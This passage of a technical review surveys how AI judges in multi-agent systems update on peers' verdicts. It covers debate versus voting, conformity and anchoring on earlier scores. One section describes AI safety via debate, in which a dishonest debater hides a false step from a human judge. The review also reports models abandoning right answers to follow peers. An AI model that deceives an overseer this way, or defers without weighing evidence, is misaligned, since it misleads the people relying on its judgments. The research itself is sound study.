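The averaging model suggests that a designer should worry mainly about who sees whom. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested this on eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The 45 test claims were divided equally into true claims, common misconceptions (such as the three-second memory of goldfish) and unsettled claims. Dhayalkar gave each model a prior opinion, showed it another agent's opinion, and read its new probability for the claim from the probabilities it assigned to the digits of its answer. The experiments produced 73,080 measurements, including controls with no message from another agent.

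Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of updates ended outside the range between the agent's own opinion and the one it saw, so the models were not simply averaging the two. Part of this was drift that also occurred without any message, but 4% to 38% of updates left the range in the opposite direction from that drift. When the two opinions were well apart, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the other agent's opinion.

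Dhayalkar then ran groups of 12 real agents for eight rounds, with each group fully connected or linked in a ring, a star or a "small world" of mostly local links. Changing the arrangement shifted a model's final probability for false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model shifted it by up to 0.82. In simulations of 10,000 agents, with update rules fitted to the measurements, the network's connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in where a group ended up.

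Four of the models produced groups that came to believe false claims: Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Gemma-3 with 4 billion. In simulation, 83% of the 7-billion Qwen groups and 88% of the Gemma-3 groups ended up believing the false claims. Real groups of these two models ended at average probabilities of 0.73 and 0.79 on false claims, compared with 0.14 for Llama-3.1-8B. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since groups of the 3-billion Qwen model rejected the false claims. But those groups also ended below 0.5 on the true claim, so their rejection looks like general doubt rather than skill at telling true from false.

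This happens because small pushes in one direction add up. If each round raises the average belief by 0.02, thirty rounds raise it by 0.6, and the starting opinions hardly matter. These groups differ in this way from the martingale, in which the expected change is zero. The wording of messages could also change the direction. With everything else fixed, switching between neutral, assertive, hedged and wordy messages moved the final average by 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model.

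The paper's title overstates what the experiments show about networks. In the large simulations, each agent heard from one random neighbour per round, however many neighbours it had, and every agent in a group followed the same update rule. This design gives a well-placed, mistaken judge little chance to dominate the way judge A did above. The study shows that a bias shared by all the agents can overwhelm the effect of the network, but leaves open how much the network matters when the agents differ. The models are also small and well behind current ones, and they exchanged opinions on single claims without examining any evidence.

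A group's agreement is informative to an observer only if the group behaves differently on true and false claims. The smallest Qwen model raised its probability by 0.23 per exchange on true claims and by 0.25 on false ones, so a confident consensus among such agents has a likelihood ratio of about 1, however many agree. Llama-3.1-8B moved up on true claims and down on false ones, so agreement in its groups is informative. Dhayalkar proposes measuring a model's drift on known falsehoods before putting it in a group, which requires only pairs of opinions, not a full debate.

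Adding agents that know the truth did not correct the simulated groups. When 10% of the agents kept their probability for the true position fixed at 0.95, the group's final average moved by at most 0.15. But consensus became less common, falling from 100% of runs to zero for Llama-3.1-8B and from 91% to 17% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

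## The case for letting evaluators argue

The models of herding and groupthink mostly let judges exchange only verdicts. But judges can also exchange evidence, calculations and objections, which can correct mistakes that counting votes would not uncover.

### Three clues and three wrong votes

Suppose three AI judges check the claim that a firm paid an invoice on time. All of them know that the invoice is dated 20 March, and each has one further document:

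- Judge A has the contract, which sets the deadline at 30 days after delivery. Half of the firm's contracts count from the invoice date instead.
- Judge B has the delivery note, which is dated 1 March. Half of the firm's deliveries arrive on the invoice date instead.
- Judge C has a bank statement that shows payment on 10 April. The firm pays the other half of its invoices within five days.

Payment was due on 31 March, so it was ten days late. No judge can work this out alone. The firm is late only if the deadline runs from delivery, the goods came early and the payment was slow, and each judge knows only that one of these is true. If the three facts are independent, each judge gives the other two a one-in-four chance of both being true. Each is therefore 75% confident that the payment was on time and approves the claim. The vote is 3–0, although the three documents together prove that the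 payment was late.

A judge whose document shows no problem is certain that the payment was on time, and a judge whose document shows one is still 75% sure, so all three judges approve every such claim, true or false. Their approvals therefore carry no information (the likelihood ratio is 1), and showing the judges one another's votes would change nothing.

Zhang and colleagues analyse this kind of loss with a theorem by David Blackwell. One signal is a garbling of another if someone who had the second, but didn't know the truth, could produce the first from it, perhaps by adding noise. Blackwell proved that no Bayesian decision-maker does better with the garbled signal, whatever the decision. Votes and debates are both garblings of the judges' documents, because the judges derive both from those documents, so the theorem doesn't show that debate is better than voting. It does imply that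 an ideal reader does at least as well with the votes and the reasons as with the votes alone, since the reader could ignore the reasons.

The judges in this example could do much better without arguing, by reporting probabilities. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for combining the probabilities of M judges:

Pr(answer | all evidence) ∝ Pr(answer)^(1−M) × the product of the judges' probabilities for that answer

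The first term stops the formula from counting the starting probability M times. The odds of a late payment start at 1 to 7. Each judge's document on its own raises them to 1 to 3, a factor of 7/3, so three documents bring them to 49 to 27, or 64%. This gives the right verdict but too little confidence, because the formula is exact only if the judges' evidence is conditionally independent. Without the first term, the formula would count the firm's good record three times and put the chance of a late payment at only 4%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which treated all answers as equally likely at the start, multiplying probabilities beat voting and debate on six question-answering benchmarks.

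### When probabilities are not enough

Even exact probabilities can omit all the information that evaluators need from one another. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If both types are equally common, each agent puts the chance of a match at 50% whatever it sees. Exchanging these probabilities therefore doesn't help the agents, but they could settle the question by sharing the connector types.

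Chu and Shen tested this on 60 cases in which agents had to decide whether a product met an order's requirements. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 cases, while passing the underlying specifications to a model gave it in all 60. Two of the three models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so for them the loss came from using probabilities as the format. In another task, where each agent had an independent sensor reading, the same two models lost nothing by reporting probabilities.

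Judges could share evidence without a conversation by sending everything they have, but a conversation helps when messages must be short and the sender doesn't know which evidence matters. In a third task, one agent had an error code and another had a manual of 16 or 64 entries. When messages could total only 64 tokens, agents that asked for the relevant entry were right in all 100 cases, compared with 74 when the second agent sent as much of the manual as would fit. The advantage disappeared once the researchers compressed the manual enough for all of it to fit.

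### Clues that nobody mentions

Judges may fail to share the evidence that matters. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents *HiddenBench*, a benchmark that measures this with 65 "hidden profile" tasks, a format from social psychology. Every agent receives the same facts, which favour a wrong option, plus a clue of its own. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

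In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate people. The facts they share make West City, reached by a bridge, and East Town, reached by a tunnel, look better than North Hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Ruling out either route takes clues from two agents.

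Across 15 models, groups chose the right option 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Further tests on 18 of the tasks show that the main problem was disclosure:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with an agent that summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and a doubt about the leading option, then all vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
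| Each agent must reveal everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Simply telling agents to share all their information worked less well. On three tasks, this instruction raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents to 47%, compared with 73% for single agents that had all the facts.

These results support private voting less than they seem to. Li and colleagues kept a computer-generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents with split information were right at most 20% of the time before discussion, so private votes were bound to do badly. Accuracy after discussion was 30.1%, still higher than any model's accuracy before it (8% to 22%). The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may share more information.

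In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tried to draw out the missing clues with a controller that decides which agent speaks next and what it should do, such as challenge the leading answer or reveal a new fact. A controller with fixed rules averaged 83% on HiddenBench across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order. Accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the option of asking a quiet agent for its facts. The comparison may favor the controller, though, because the system uses extra computation to try out every possible next step before choosing one. The published scores also appear to be out of 45 for the controller and out of 195 for the baselines, so the two may not have covered the same tasks.

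Sharing only some of the evidence may not help at all. *PACE* gives the example of three agents who each see one fair coin toss and must say whether the total number of heads is odd. Knowing any two tosses still leaves a 50% chance that the total is odd, while knowing all three gives the answer.

### New computation without new evidence

Judges often all have the same file, in which case the bound on closed debates implies that their messages cannot add information about the answer. But *PACE* points out that real models, unlike an ideal reader, improve when they use more computation on the same evidence.

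Suppose the judges must decide whether 8,051 is prime. A judge that reads "83 × 97" in a message can show that it isn't with one multiplication, instead of trying one divisor after another. The message saves this work even though it adds no information in the technical sense, since the question already determines the answer.

Still, the judges might have found the factors by working alone for longer. A fair test therefore compares debate with private work that uses as many tokens. *PACE* calculates that a debate among K agents over T rounds costs as much as

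KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

private answers, where r is the length of an answer as a share of the prompt and answer together. The second term is the cost of reading the other agents' messages. If r is one half, five agents debating for two rounds use as many tokens as 20 private answers, so comparing them with a vote of five would favour the debate.

By this standard, debate has done poorly. *PACE* reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared against a baseline that sampled several answers. Against sampled or budget-matched baselines, multi-agent systems were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average. In *PACE*'s own experiment on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, debate scored 1.5 points below private voting with the same number of tokens. Computation is therefore a good reply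 to the claim that a closed debate can't help, but it doesn't show that debate is the best use of the tokens.

Discussion can also cause harmful revisions, in which an agent changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing other agents' answers. *PACE* calculates the starting accuracy above which these revisions outnumber corrections, assuming that both happen at constant rates. If a round corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right ones wrong, this break-even accuracy is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. Agents who start at 70% accuracy rise to 72%, while those who start at 80% fall to 78%.

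### Confidence and critique

In the martingale model of debate, each answer an agent sees adds one count to its belief, and the expected belief in the right answer never changes. Two papers from January 2026 change how agents update their beliefs so that the expected belief in the right answer rises.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, give confident answers more weight when an agent updates its belief. Suppose an agent has 7 counts for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 70%. It then sees one answer from another agent who is also right 70% of the time. If right answers come with more confidence, and so add two counts while wrong ones add one, the first agent's belief in the right answer becomes 9/12 with probability 0.7 and 7/11 with probability 0.3, which averages 71.6%. If wrong answers come with more confidence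 and the counts are reversed, the average is 68.4%.

Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer rises in expectation if more confident answers are more likely to be right. This helps in a particular debate only if agents are more confident in right answers than in wrong answers to the same question. If their confidence reflects only how easy the question is, right and wrong answers to it carry equal weight, and the expected rise disappears.

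Because language models are often confident when wrong, Zhu and colleagues trained two small models to state high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, and to use one another's confidence when revising. They compared this with training that rewarded only right answers, and the debates under both methods started from equally varied answers. Confidence training did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 1.6 points. The result supports collecting confidence scores, but not necessarily showing them to other judges, since a system could instead collect them privately and give more confident votes more weight.

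Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a term for "private critique", meaning what an agent concludes for itself after reading the others' reasoning. Let p be the agent's belief in the right answer, A its total counts, N the number of answers it sees and m the number of counts its critique adds. Then

expected new belief = p + δ/(A + m + N)

Here δ is the average number of critique counts that go to the right answer, minus the mp that would go there if the critique only repeated the agent's existing belief. Suppose the agent again starts with 7 counts to 3, sees nine answers, and adds two critique counts, of which 80% go to the right answer. Then δ is 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2, and belief in the right answer rises by 0.2/21, or about one percentage point. The same δ adds only 0.6 points in the next round, because the agent has more counts by then. The agents' answers also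 become more alike with each round, which weakens the final vote. Liu and colleagues therefore expect debate to help early and then level off or decline, as it did in three of their four mathematics tests.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to critique better by showing it two of its own solutions, usually with different answers, and rewarding it for reaching the right answer. Majority votes among five copies of the trained model averaged 56.7% across four tests before a round of debate and 61.6% after it. Without this training, debate lowered the average from 54.2% to 53.6%. But more private votes may have helped just as much as debate. On MATH500, the largest test, a vote of only four private answers from the trained model scored 88.4%, compared with 88.2% for the debate. Voting averaged 65.0% across all four tests, using four private answers on MATH500 and 32 on each of the others.

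### Why a lie may be hard to defend

The agents discussed so far have all been trying to find the right answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method meant to work even when an agent might lie about something too complex for a human to check. The method trains two agents to argue against each other, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The paper's central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

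In one example, the agents debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare all possible destinations, because if Bob had a better objection to Alaska, or Alice a better one to Bali, they would have used it. The line of argument they choose is therefore evidence about all the others.

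A mathematical example shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below a million and how many are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob points out a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 steps they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computation can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. The same judge could settle only problems in NP, which is probably a much smaller class, by checking written solutions alone.

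The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that an honest debater might have to simulate an exponential number of steps, and they design debates in which far fewer are enough. However, the debaters must write out a complete argument that a human could check, which gives up much of the advantage of following a single line of argument.

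A dishonest debater can also exploit the splitting by breaking an easy question into many subclaims that are too hard for anyone to check. The honest opponent may know that one of them is false but be unable to find which one, and so lose. This "obfuscated arguments problem" arose in early experiments as well as in theory. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem by changing who has to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, offers the subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then show that a particular probability is too high or too low. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins, so hiding a mistake no longer helps the prover.

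This protocol rejects some true claims because the prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. A chain of 100 independent steps isn't stable, because it has a 37% chance of being right if each step is 99% likely to be right, but a 90% chance if each is 99.9% likely. A judge who can't tell 99% from 99.9% has little reason to trust such an argument.

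Competition also doesn't guarantee debaters will say anything useful. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, show that a debate can settle into a state where the messages are unrelated to the truth and the judge ignores them. Neither debater can then gain by changing its messages, and the judge has no reason to start listening. This is a worst case, and Chen and colleagues note that competitive debate was informative in other experiments.

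### Disagreement lost to consensus

Chen and colleagues also analyse debates in which the agents try to agree, and prove that consensus can leave out the most useful part of a discussion. Suppose a judge's own reading gives odds of 3 to 1 that an answer is correct. One debater makes a point that doubles the odds, and the other raises an objection that divides them by ten. The odds are now 6 to 10, so the judge should reject the answer. If the debaters drop the objection in order to agree, a judge who takes their consensus at face value reaches odds of 6 to 1 and approves the answer.

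A judge who knows that the debaters drop objections would be more cautious, but couldn't recover the missing ones. Chen and colleagues prove that even an ideal judge makes at least as many mistakes with the filtered messages as with the full discussion, and strictly more if the dropped disagreements would sometimes have reversed its decision. This follows from the same reasoning as Blackwell's theorem, because the consensus is a garbling of the discussion that produced it.

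In one set of experiments, pairs of models looked for errors in other models' answers. The two models in a pair often made different mistakes. If each pair had always followed whichever member was right, it would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than its better member alone. Pairs that sought consensus achieved little of this improvement when one model was much stronger, because the stronger model tended to give up correct judgments to agree with the weaker one.

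Chen and colleagues instead propose a collaborative debate, in which agents add missing evidence and check each other's quotations, and it did better in their tests. Their theoretical ranking of collaboration first, consensus second and competition last is less convincing, because it compares the best possible outcomes of the first two with the worst possible outcome of competition.

### When an exchange can help

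Interaction can improve on the best use of the private verdicts only if it carries something that those verdicts do not. Let Y be the right answer, V the private verdicts, M the messages and X everything else that the reader of the messages already has. At least one of these must hold:

- The messages carry evidence, so that I(Y;M | X,V) > 0. They contain information about the answer that is in neither the reader's file nor the verdicts.
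- The messages carry computation. They add no information in this sense, but they help a reader with limited computation to reach a conclusion that it would otherwise have missed.
- The messages carry calibrated confidence. Among answers to the same question, right ones come with more confidence than wrong ones. (This is strictly a form of evidence, but judges can pass it on without giving reasons.)

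Meeting one of these conditions is not enough, because the judges must also share what they have and interpret it correctly.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, use a similar idea to decide whether to debate. They reconcile the martingale result with a rival theory, in which debate helps if at least one agent starts with a response that clearly fits the truth. In their system, a leader agent first answers alone and stops if its token probabilities indicate confidence. Otherwise, it consults the other agents one at a time. The system performed about as well as full debates and used about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent.

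Yoa and colleagues prove that the gain in accuracy is at least the product of three numbers: how often the leader is unsure, how often the agents it consults then supply a right response, and how much such a response raises the leader's accuracy. If the leader is unsure in 30% of cases, receives a right response in half of those, and becomes 20 percentage points more accurate when it does, overall accuracy rises by at least 3 points. But the proof assumes that when no consulted agent supplies a right response, the leader does no worse on average than if it had kept its first answer. This assumption could fail if wrong but persuasive responses lead an unsure leader to abandon right first answers.

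## What AI evaluators do when shown other verdicts

The case for hiding verdicts assumes that judges weigh earlier verdicts against their own findings and defer when the earlier verdicts are stronger. A language model might instead adopt whatever answer appears in its prompt, regardless of what it found. If it always does this, its agreement adds no evidence for that answer.

### Changes that need no peers

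A judge that changes its verdict after seeing others may not have changed it because of them, since language models often give a different answer when asked the same question twice. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, first answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro without seeing one another's answers. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy then answered again in three separate calls, all starting from its first answer. It reconsidered without seeing the others' answers in one call, saw their answers in another, and saw both their answers and reasoning in the third.

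The agents changed 37.0% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 46.9% when they saw the others' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. A researcher who hadn't tested the agents alone might have attributed all of the 46.9% to conformity.

Hao and colleagues count a change of answer as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone, changed it after seeing the others' answers, and switched to an answer that one of them had given. Of the 2,436 changes made after seeing the others' answers, 960 (39.4%) met all three conditions. In 1,342 cases (55.1%), the agent had also changed its answer when alone. In the remaining 134, it switched to an answer that nobody had given. Conformity occurred in 29.3% of the cases in which the agent had kept its answer when alone.

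The strict test is better than counting every change, but it can overcount or undercount peer influence. An agent that wavers at random may keep its answer in one call and change it in the next, whatever its peers say. An agent may also change its answer when alone and still follow its peers when it sees their verdicts. The difference between 46.9% and 37.0% suggests a net effect of only about ten percentage points, but it misses cases where seeing the other verdicts stopped an agent from changing its answer.

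Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers when alone and 48% when it saw its peers' answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 12% when alone. The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answers. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

Of the 960 changes, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 switched from one wrong answer to another. To see whether the agents could tell good advice from bad, we can compare right and wrong first answers that had the same number of supporters among the four peers. An agent that considered only the number of supporters would abandon both equally often. The table covers answers that the agent had kept when alone, and its last column covers only cases in which at least one peer had the right answer.

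| Peers who shared the agent's first answer | Right answers abandoned for a peer's wrong one | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% |

When the level of support was equal, agents corrected 33% of wrong answers and abandoned 24% of right ones. They had some ability to tell which answer was better, but the number of supporters had a much larger effect. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they scripted the answers of four peers in 250 cases where GPT-4o had started with a wrong answer. GPT-4o ended up right 5.6% of the time when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was right and the other three agreed on a wrong answer, 61.2% when two were right and 89.2% when three were.

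### The same words without a speaker

A prompt that shows a model its peers' verdicts also repeats an answer several times, and the repetition alone may influence the model. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested this with no peers in the prompt. Six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters each answered a multiple-choice question, saw six lines of text that all asserted the same wrong answer, and answered again. The table shows how often the models changed a right answer.

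| What the model saw before answering again | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, with no answer | 19.7% |
| "The answer is B", six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same line from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same line from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect remained when nobody was named. Attributing the lines to people weakened the effect, while the expert panel added 13 points. Repeating one line could also persuade more than several named speakers each asserting the answer once. If this holds for AI judges, a log that accidentally records one verdict three times may influence the next judge about as much as three separate verdicts.

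The models were selective about which text they copied. When the lines named a nonexistent option as the answer, the models abandoned only 15.2% of their right answers. They also gave in much less often when a prefix attributed the lines to a random string than to a source that sounded like evidence. A model could reasonably take an unexplained "The answer is B" for an answer key, so the experiment doesn't prove that the models were irrational.

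Some of the 66.5% was probably confusion rather than deference. When all six lines gave the right answer, models that had started with that answer still abandoned it 25.7% of the time. The models also had to choose an option without reasoning first, which current judges usually don't have to do.

### A score left in the file

In real systems, the metadata shown to a judge often includes an earlier score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* describes an experiment in which eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers of moderate to good quality. In the baseline condition, the judge saw no metadata. In the second, it saw metadata labeling the text as a revision. In the third, the metadata also included an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random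 from below the pass mark. The judges didn't know that the score was random.

Across 192,000 calls, seven of the eight judges gave lower grades in the third condition than in the baseline. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for DeepSeek-R1, and close to zero for the two larger Llama models. Measured in standard deviations of each judge's own scores, the smallest Llama model's grades changed the most, by 0.71. The share of texts passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 for GPT-4.1.

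A judge that treats an earlier score as evidence should react more strongly to a 1.0 than to a 3.9. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 reacted the same way to both: its grade almost always began with a 5 in the baseline and with a 4 when it saw metadata containing either score. On a summarisation task, each one-point drop in the earlier score lowered its grade by about 0.27 points. So the same model seems to respond to the size of the earlier score on some tasks and only to its presence on others. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number, and it did not test high scores.

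The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6% of these correctly when it couldn't see the classifier's label and 11.3% when it could. The classifier had labelled the other 219 correctly, and for these the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a false label. GPT-4.1 switched to the false label on 10.2% of the messages that it judged correctly when shown no label.

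GPT-4.1's agreement with the classifier's old label was weak evidence that the label was right, even when GPT-4.1 couldn't see it. Without seeing the labels, GPT-4.1 agreed with 76.3% of the right ones and 65.8% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.16. When it could see them, it agreed with 81.5% of the wrong ones, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.23 even if it had agreed with every right one. The two models' shared errors limited the value of their agreement whether or not the classifier's labels influenced GPT-4.1.

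Two remedies, an instruction to reason step by step and a warning to ignore the metadata, gave mixed results. On one summarisation task, the earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's grade by 0.43 points with no remedy, 0.63 with the instruction and 0.46 with the warning. With the marketing messages, the warning removed the 7.8-point loss of accuracy that false labels had caused. But even with the warning, GPT-4.1 corrected fewer of the classifier's errors when it could see the old labels. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is the only remedy sure to work.

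### Evidence to weigh or an answer to adopt

Switching to another judge's verdict can be the right decision. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time and a colleague with independent errors is right 90% of the time. If they disagree, the odds are 27 to 7 that the colleague is right, so the judge should switch. As in the cascade models, it should also switch if several equally good colleagues who err independently all disagree with it. In many conformity experiments, researchers script the panel's verdicts to be wrong. The AI models being tested have no way to detect this, so a high rate of harmful revision doesn't by itself show poor judgment. A better test is whether a model gives enough weight to its own findings.

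Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran such a test, with more than ten million trials on twelve models. They measured the probability that a model gave to each possible answer, showed it an answer from a tool, a user or another source, and measured the probabilities again. If we take any two answers, their model of the change is

log odds after = w × log odds before + evidence from the source

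A model that followed Bayes' rule would give its earlier view full weight (w = 1) and add the new evidence to it. Kawada and Kellis found that w was between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems in every model they measured, so the models discounted their earlier views. They discounted these views more when the new answer came from a tool than when it came from a user.

Suppose a judge is 90% sure that an answer is wrong and then sees an approval from a colleague who is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the judge's odds that the answer is wrong should fall from 9:1 to 27:7, or 79%. With w at 0.4, the initial odds shrink to 9^0.4, or about 2.4:1, and the colleague's approval then brings them almost to even. With w at 0.2, the judge approves the answer.

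Some discounting could be sensible if a model's probabilities are overconfident. The behavior in Kawada and Kellis's other main result is harder to justify. They asked models to check proposed answers and separately observed whether the models used those answers in a task. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when checking. One model rejected every invalid answer and then used all of them. These models could evaluate the evidence, but their evaluation had almost no effect on what they did. It might therefore be better for a developer to ask for the check first and let its result determine the verdict.

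Models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had already considered it plausible. A judge is therefore especially likely to accept another judge's mistake if it tends to make the same mistake itself. Similar judges already share errors, and seeing one another's verdicts adds to that problem.

The same outside evidence helped weak models and harmed strong ones. A strong judge placed last in a chain should therefore record its own verdict before it sees the others. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) give an example with small models that exchanged reasons. Two copies of Llama-3.1-8B and one of the weaker Mistral-7B scored 52% on a general knowledge test when they voted privately, and 44% after two rounds of discussion. Groups with two copies of the stronger GPT-4o-mini and one Mistral lost at most two points on the same test and on a mathematics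 test, which is within the margin of error.

Reasons can make bad advice more persuasive, even though they should help a judge reject it. Hao and colleagues showed three models a peer's wrong answer, either alone or with different kinds of supporting text. They chose cases in which GPT-4o was likely to accept the wrong answer, so the differences in acceptance rates between conditions matter more than the rates themselves.

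| What came with the peer's wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| An assertion that it was right | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that did not address the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer more often when the answer came with text that only resembled reasoning. DeepSeek adopted it less often in that case, as a judge that read the text critically would. All three models were most likely to accept a plausible but wrong argument. Evaluating that argument might have required solving the problem, which they presumably had trouble doing.

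### Why harmful revisions are hard to block

A developer might let judges revise their verdicts but try to block the harmful revisions. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) argues that this is difficult. A revision is harmful if the first answer was right, so a system has to know whether it was before deciding whether to block the revision. That is the same question the judge was trying to answer. A filter that relies on the judge's stated confidence, word probabilities or internal activations can only be as good as the information these contain about whether the judge was right.

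Hu calls this information self-knowledge and measures it with the AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The score is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six families of open models. Scores didn't rise steadily with model size, and were between 0.67 and 0.83 for most Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Combining three signals didn't beat the best single one, and measuring how much a model's answers varied across up to 24 draws didn't help either. Most of the tests used multiple-choice questions, but two models scored between 0.58 and 0.85 on two sets of mathematics problems with open answers.

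The argument assumes that switching away from a wrong answer helps. On questions with several options, the switch may only replace one wrong answer with another, as it did in 316 of Hao and colleagues' 960 cases.

An imperfect filter can still be useful, so the paper's title goes too far. If the signal has bell-shaped distributions of equal width for right and wrong answers, as Hu assumes in modeling a filter, a filter with a score of 0.89 can block 81% of harmful revisions, but it also blocks 19% of beneficial ones. With a score of 0.64, it would block about 60% of harmful revisions and 40% of beneficial ones. But if only 10 revisions in 100 were harmful, even the better filter would block 8 harmful revisions and 17 beneficial ones. Whether to use a filter therefore depends on how common harmful revisions are, as well as on self-knowledge.

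Hu also tried to make models more or less confident in their first answers by changing their internal activations. At moderate strengths, harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together. This is weak evidence for Llama-3.1-8B, because the moderate settings hardly changed how often it revised. The strongest setting was more selective on a small Qwen model, cutting harmful revisions from 96% to 33% and beneficial ones from 98% to 68%. Hu rejects this as a practical way to limit harmful revisions because it also prevents corrections, but it could raise accuracy where most revisions are harmful.

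Hao and colleagues' attempt to block conformity in GPT-4o supports Hu's main point. They predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and gave the top fifth a prompt encouraging independence. In this group, harmful revisions fell by 1.4 percentage points, beneficial revisions fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably improve. The predictor could identify agents that were likely to change their answers, but not whether the change was likely to be harmful.

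An external check avoids the limit because it adds information the judge didn't have. For example, if a test shows that a program fails, a system doesn't need to use the judge's confidence that the program worked.

### Groups that start out mostly wrong

When several agents revise together, their errors can reinforce one another. Hu ran groups of 6 to 24 agents that answered alone, then revised their answers over three rounds. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached the right consensus 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the run, compared with 0% to 32% for groups that started mostly wrong. Results were similar on ARC, a set of science questions. Adding more agents made no difference.

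Hu estimates the tipping point with a simple model. Let p be the share of agents who start with the right answer, μ the share of wrong agents who chose the most popular wrong answer, and r the average confidence of wrong agents divided by that of right ones. If each agent adopts the answer with the most confidence behind it, the right answer wins when

p > (1 − p) × μ × r

The tipping point is therefore p* = μr/(1 + μr). With the measured averages of μ = 0.61 and r = 0.95, it is about 0.37, and it ranged from 0.36 to 0.39 across four models. It is below one half because wrong agents split their votes among several answers. The groups' actual behaviour changed at about this point, although Hu had not fitted the mathematical model to those runs.

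If right and wrong agents are equally confident, this is the same condition under which the right answer gets the most votes in a private ballot. So in Hu's model, revision usually turns a divided vote into a unanimous one without changing which answer wins, as in the earlier example of nine judges with one signal each. Hu calculates that a filter would need an AUROC of about 0.96 to prevent most of these wrong consensuses, well above the 0.89 that the best model reached. The groups were small and had only three rounds of revision, so longer exchanges might turn out differently.

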